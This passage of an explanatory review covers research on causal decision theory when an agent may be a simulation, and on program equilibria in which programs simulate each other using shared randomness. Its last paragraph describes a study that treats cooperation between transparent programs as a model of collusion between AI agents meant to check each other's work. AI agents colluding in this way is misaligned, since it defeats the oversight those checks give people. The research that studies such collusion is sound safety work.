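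One solution is to approximate the dependence function, which works whenever that function is continuous. Dorothea imagines that Theodora runs *N* simulations at each awakening, notes the fraction that cooperate and applies the square-root function to that fraction. As *N* grows, this gets closer to Theodora's real behaviour, and for a large enough *N*, CDT permits only cooperating with certainty. More generally, some sequence of permitted policies always approaches the set of ex ante optimal ones. This result is weak on its own, because with strange enough approximations, many bad policies are also limits of permitted ones. The optimal set differs in that permitted policies approach it under every sequence of approximations.

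The local approach requires a differentiable dependence function, one with a well-defined slope everywhere. Dorothea starts from the policy she expects to follow and imagines simulations that correctly reproduce the effects of small departures from it. If she expects to cooperate, one simulation per awakening is enough. Oddly, the simulations she believes in depend on what she expects to do, though she doesn't think she causes them.

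Cooper and colleagues then drop the simulations altogether. Their most general rule, Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT), also needs a differentiable function. When the agent's policy *π* moves a small step *ε* towards another policy *π*′, the other party's policy changes approximately as follows:

*F*(*π* + *ε*(*π*′ − *π*)) ≈ *F*(*π*) + *ερ*(*τ*(*π*′) − *F*(*π*)).

Here *τ* translates the agent's act into the other party's response, and the weight *ρ* measures how fast that party moves towards the response. The credence in each position is proportional to *ρ* times the expected number of times the position occurs. If a simulation model exists, *ρ* can be the number of simulations, in which case GGT gives exactly the same beliefs as that model.

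For the drugged Dorothea, the paper uses a weight of 0.8 for being Dorothea and 2 for each of Theodora's two appearances, so her credence that she is Dorothea is 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. If she is Dorothea, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that both awakenings go well by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. The expected gain from cooperating is (5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6.

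| Method, if Dorothea expects to cooperate | Credence in being herself | Expected gain from cooperating | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation with *N* simulations per awakening | 1/(2*N* + 1) | about 0.8/(2*N* + 1) | 2*N* + 1 |
| Local simulation | 1/3 | 4/15 | 3 |
| GGT | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4.8 |

In every row, the gain times the total weight is 0.8, the rate at which Dorothea's ex ante payoff rises with *p*, so the methods lead to the same decision here. Multiplying by 1.5 in the 75% case is one example of this calculation.

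The table also shows a weakness. Dorothea's credence in being herself could be 1/3, 1/6 or practically nothing, and GGT allows infinitely many other weights. If these are supposed to be beliefs about a fact, it is strange that the facts of the case allow so many different values. Cooper and colleagues do rule out the crudest wishful thinking, since the beliefs cannot depend on the payoffs. Still, the numbers look more like a device for making the causal calculation come out right than an estimate of where Dorothea is.

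### Where the method fails

No reasonable set of beliefs reconciles CDT with the optimal policy for every discontinuous dependence function. The paper proves this with an example in which a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that the agent will drink it with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking 0 and drinking poisoned wine −100, so the only optimal policy is never to drink.

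Suppose the agent expects to follow that policy. If the agent is in the demon's position, the choice makes no difference, because nobody will drink the wine. If the agent is the person holding the bottle, the wine is safe and drinking it gains 1. Any nonzero credence in being that person therefore makes drinking look better, so CDT does not permit abstaining. The proof assumes only that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that exists, thinks their act influences what that copy does, and gives no credence to situations that never occur.

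The example depends on a demon that can detect even the smallest chance of drinking. If the demon instead watched 1,000 simulations and poisoned the wine when any of them drank, the best policy would be to drink about one time in 200,000, and CDT would permit that. The failure may therefore seem unlikely for human beings, but it is more likely for a computer program, because a predictor with the source code might be able to calculate the program's probabilities directly.

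The method also requires the agent and its copies to randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show this by adapting a problem that Oesterheld and Conitzer used in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) to argue that CDT leads agents to give money away voluntarily. An agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation declined. An agent who can randomise separately from the simulation should toss a coin to pick a box, for an average profit of $0.50. If the agent and the simulation always make the same choice, any box the agent takes is empty, so it should decline. But an agent who expects to decline will think each box has an even chance of holding $3, so CDT will favour paying $1 for one.

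### Whether an agent could be a prediction

A more basic objection is that a predictor need not contain anything that the agent could be, such as a simulation. It might base its prediction on the agent's DNA, or on what sort of person tends to one-box. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps whether you identify with something should depend only on how it behaves. If you believe that the prediction will match your act exactly, you should perhaps treat it as a copy of yourself, even if nobody ran a simulation.

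This is plausible for a detailed simulation, but much less so for a table of statistics. It also requires agents to set aside evidence about who they are. If the twins wore shoes of different colours, Dorothea could see from her own that she was not Theodora, and ordinary CDT would tell her to defect. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave such observations out of their model so that Dorothea can still give some credence to being Theodora.

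Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the paper. Neal's article discusses some of the same questions without citing it, and he would limit the argument to cases where the predictor simulates thoughts. He thinks that near-perfect prediction of human choices would require such simulation, and that CDT then rightly recommends taking one box. For less accurate predictors, he describes a town of Norwegian and Italian families, where a predictor might reach 80% accuracy using church membership or library loans. This predictor doesn't simulate anyone, so the townspeople have no reason to think they might be simulations. Neal concludes that they should take both boxes, whereas the approach of Cooper and colleagues implies that they should take one.

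A committed causal theorist could also question the paper's target, the ex ante optimal policy, because it is the policy that looks best according to EDT. Cooper and colleagues say in an appendix that if the predictor used the agent's DNA, a CDT agent choosing a commitment at any time after birth would still commit to two-boxing, because the commitment could not change the prediction. Their theorems therefore show that CDT can permit the policy that EDT favours in advance, given suitable beliefs, but they don't give a causal theorist an independent reason to want that policy.

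It is also unsettled whether anyone is obliged to hold the suitable beliefs. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that there is no rationally compelling way to assign credences to purely self-locating questions, such as which of two identical copies one is. On that view, an agent who knows that the predictor ran exactly one simulation may split their credence evenly and take one box, but could just as rationally be certain they are the real agent and take both.

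## The 2025 paper on programs that simulate one another

In the 2024 paper, one party simulated another to predict it. In Cooper's 2025 paper, every player does this at once. Cooper and colleagues wanted to know which outcomes computer programs can sustain if each one runs the others before it acts. They published the paper that April in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on artificial intelligence. According to its acknowledgements, Cooper began the project at CLR.

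### Program games and the folk theorem

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the source code of the other players' programs and then chooses an action on the player's behalf. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different one.

In the prisoner's dilemma between the twins, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 2, so neither gains by switching. Several researchers found this program independently from 1984 onwards, and Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program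 equilibrium" in 2004.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result that a wide range of payoffs can occur in equilibrium. His theorem covers any payoffs that the players could produce by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. This is the most a player can get when the others try to minimize that player's payoff, and in this prisoner's dilemma it is 2. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies, but so does an outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 80% of the time, for payoffs of 2.4 and 3.4 respectively. In episode 49 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2026), Oesterheld said he had very mixed feelings about such theorems because many of the outcomes they allow are bad for somebody.

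The copy-only program is also brittle. Both programs defect if one player's code has an extra space or a harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Two people who both wanted to cooperate but wrote their programs separately would probably end up with 2 each.

### Proving and simulating

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. For example, it could search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. When two such programs meet, each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. It states that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

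If it were provable that both programs cooperate, each program would find a proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional claim, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate, even if they search only for proofs up to some sufficiently large length.

But the method depends on proving things about the opponent, and Cooper and colleagues point out that this may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. Running a network is much easier than proving what it will do.

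The obvious program of this kind runs its opponent and copies the result, but two such programs would call each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that does the following:

1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the action.

When two of these programs play each other, each program in the chain of simulations ends it with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

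A player who always defects against this program gets 5 with probability ε and 2 otherwise, or 2 + 3ε on average. This is less than the 3 from cooperating if ε is below 1/3. A player who cooperates with probability *c* gets 2 + 3ε + (1 − 3ε)*c* on average, which increases with *c* whenever ε is below 1/3, so occasional defection is also worse than always cooperating.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proved that this program and several proof-based ones cooperate with each other. A drawback of this program is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 5. Oesterheld told Filan that this might not be a mistake against a sophisticated opponent, who could have chosen at random between an unconditional cooperator and programs that check how you treat unconditional cooperators.

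### Why a third player causes trouble

With three players, a program would ideally simulate both of the others, but each simulation could then start two more. If ε is 0.1, a program starts 1.8 simulations on average, those start 3.24 more, and the number keeps growing. Let *x* be the probability that the process ever stops. It stops if the program acts immediately, which has probability ε, or if both of its simulations stop, so *x* = ε + (1 − ε)*x*². For ε below 1/2, the relevant solution is ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε is 0.1. The program would then run forever about 89% of the time.

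A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random. This works in a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, where players can punish any defection by defecting too. It fails in Cooper and colleagues' motivating example, where it matters who defected first.

In that game, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing, which counts as cooperating, or punish player 2 or player 3 by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other.

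| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs (players 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 6, 6, 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 11, 3 |
| Punishes player 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 8, 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | Defects | 0, 8, 8 |
| Punishes player 2 | Defects | Defects | 0, 5, 11 |
| Punishes player 3 | Defects | Defects | 0, 11, 5 |

If player 2 defects and only one of the others punishes it, player 2 still gets 8, more than the 6 it would get by cooperating. If both punish it, it gets only 5. But if player 1 punishes player 3 by mistake, player 2 gets 11. Player 1 could make this mistake if it simulates only player 3 and sees it defect, because it can't tell whether player 3 is punishing player 2 or defecting unprovoked.

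### The algorithm with shared randomness

The new programs avoid runaway simulation by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and then takes these steps:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. This count is its time step.
2. If the count is zero, it acts at once, following its policy for the start of a game.
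3. Otherwise, it simulates every program, including itself, at each earlier time step. It does this by removing numbers from the front of the list before passing the list on.
4. It gives the history of simulated actions to its policy, which chooses the real action.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The program is on time step 2. It first removes two numbers and runs all the programs on a list that starts with 0.04, so they act immediately. Then it removes only the first number and runs all the programs on a list that starts with 0.35. These simulated programs are on time step 1, so they check what every program did on step 0 before acting. The program then has a history of two rounds, which it can use to identify which programs defected first.

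In effect, the programs play a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, and only the last round is real. Much like the agent in the 2024 paper, a program can't distinguish simulation from reality, because it receives the same kind of list in both. It therefore can't cooperate in simulation and defect in reality.

In the three-player game, the policy can be to cooperate until somebody defects and then punish the first defector permanently. Suppose player 2 always defects. With probability ε, the real decision falls on time step 0, when nobody has seen a defection, and player 2 gets 11. Otherwise the other two punish, and player 2 gets 5. The average is 11ε + 5(1 − ε) = 5 + 6ε, which is no better than 6 if ε is at most 1/6. Waiting until a later time step to defect gives the same threshold.

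Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. With a small enough ε, the programs can sustain any payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff and that the players could reach using shared random signals. Some of these payoffs are impossible to reach when players randomise independently.

The programs almost surely stop, but for small ε their average running time is infinite, because each level of simulation multiplies the number of simulations by at least the number of players. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store their results, each needs only one simulation per time step, and the average running time becomes finite.

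A program might also use private random numbers, which would make simulations of it unreliable. The algorithm replaces any simulated action that uses such numbers with a special symbol, which the policy can treat as an offence. This is rather strict, and Oesterheld accepted in the interview that people may want to allow some private randomness, for example to choose a password.

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton had already used coordinated stopping in 2023 for programs that decide whether to disclose private information. Their programs could observe each other's probabilities directly, whereas Cooper's observe only individual actions and have to work from a longer history.

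### What fails without shared randomness

Without a shared list, each program uses its own list for all its simulations, so the programs simulate different histories. One program's simulations may include a defection while another's have everybody cooperating.

This disagreement is harmless if payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Average payoffs then depend only on how often each player takes each action, not on whether two players act together. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such games without shared randomness. The theorem covers the twins' prisoner's dilemma and the three-player example, where they calculate that cooperation is stable if ε is below 1/6.

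Other games require players to punish at the same moment. In the paper's example, three pirates have stolen 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects runs off with 14, and those who cooperated get nothing. At most two pirates can do this. Any pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

With shared randomness, the other two pirates detect a defection together and both hire lawyers, so pirate 1 doesn't gain by defecting. Without it, pirate 1 can use a private random number to defect three quarters of the time. Each of the others then independently detects the defection with a probability of at most 3/4. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages about 10.66, which is also better than 10.

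Programs can sometimes do better than the new algorithm by simulating differently. Consider a trust game in which player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double and can either keep all $6 or return $4. Without shared randomness, the new algorithm can't sustain an equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns $4. A simpler program can do so by simulating player 2 twice with independent random numbers and sending the money only if player 2 returns $4 both times. One simulation would not be enough, because player 2 could keep all $6 a quarter of the time and average $2.25 instead of $2. With two simulations, a player 2 who keeps all $6 with probability *q* averages 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³ dollars, which is never more than $2.

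No such improvement works for the pirates. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use the others' code only by running it, except those that punish by running forever. They show that here too, each program is on some random time step and can detect only defections on earlier steps.

Let *t* be the latest step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from that step on. Punishing pirate 1 by defecting fails, because pirate 1 would still average at least 10.5. Lawyers can deter pirate 1 only if pirate 2 reaches step *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect from that step on, and deterring this would require pirate 1 to reach step *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of *t*.

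Tennenholtz's theorem covers full cooperation between the pirates, so simulation without shared randomness cannot achieve every outcome that exact copies can. The full set of outcomes that such simulation can achieve is an open question, even for two players.

### Readable code and shared randomness in practice

Program games are a fairly literal model of some possible uses of AI. Oesterheld's example is a charity that publishes the source code of the system it uses to decide on donations. But he told Filan he expects agents usually won't see each other's full code, partly because their owners will want to keep secrets. Language models are an intermediate case, since another party might know an agent's prompt but not the model's weights.

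Simulation doesn't require anyone to understand the weights, but this algorithm must control the random numbers that a simulated program receives. Someone who can only query a company's model usually lacks that control. The players must also use the same source of randomness and the same ε for the folk theorem to apply. If they choose different values of ε, the programs still stop, but their interaction no longer corresponds to a repeated game.

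Shared randomness may be easier to arrange. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player could put a random string of bits in their program, and the programs would combine the strings to generate a common list. No player can bias the result if the other players choose their strings at random and everyone commits to a string before seeing the others'. Finite strings create a last possible time step, and a program that knew it was on that step could safely defect, but long strings should make this hard to exploit.

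Unpredictable randomness also causes problems when only one player can simulate the other. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues found in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2025) that simulation may then fail to benefit both players in some trust games. It can still help in others, for instance if the simulating player can choose how much to trust.

Reading an opponent's code has proved difficult when program games are actually played. It was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), and a later tournament gave programs a built-in way to simulate their opponents. Language models may make this easier, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies.

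In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. Newer models would very likely do better. But the models tested made significantly more mistakes on programs that used randomness, as Cooper's do, which is a reason to run such programs instead of trying to read them.

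Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Between rounds, each copy could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit for tat that relied on the history of play. Each pair of programs played ten moves per round, so they could cooperate through ordinary reciprocity. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cooperation in a single encounter, which Cooper's programs are meant to achieve.

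Programs may not need full access to each other's code to cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In prisoner's dilemma experiments with a fixed library of programs, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in simulated evolution. But the paper uses this cooperation to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work, where a designer may want to limit how much the agents can learn about one another.
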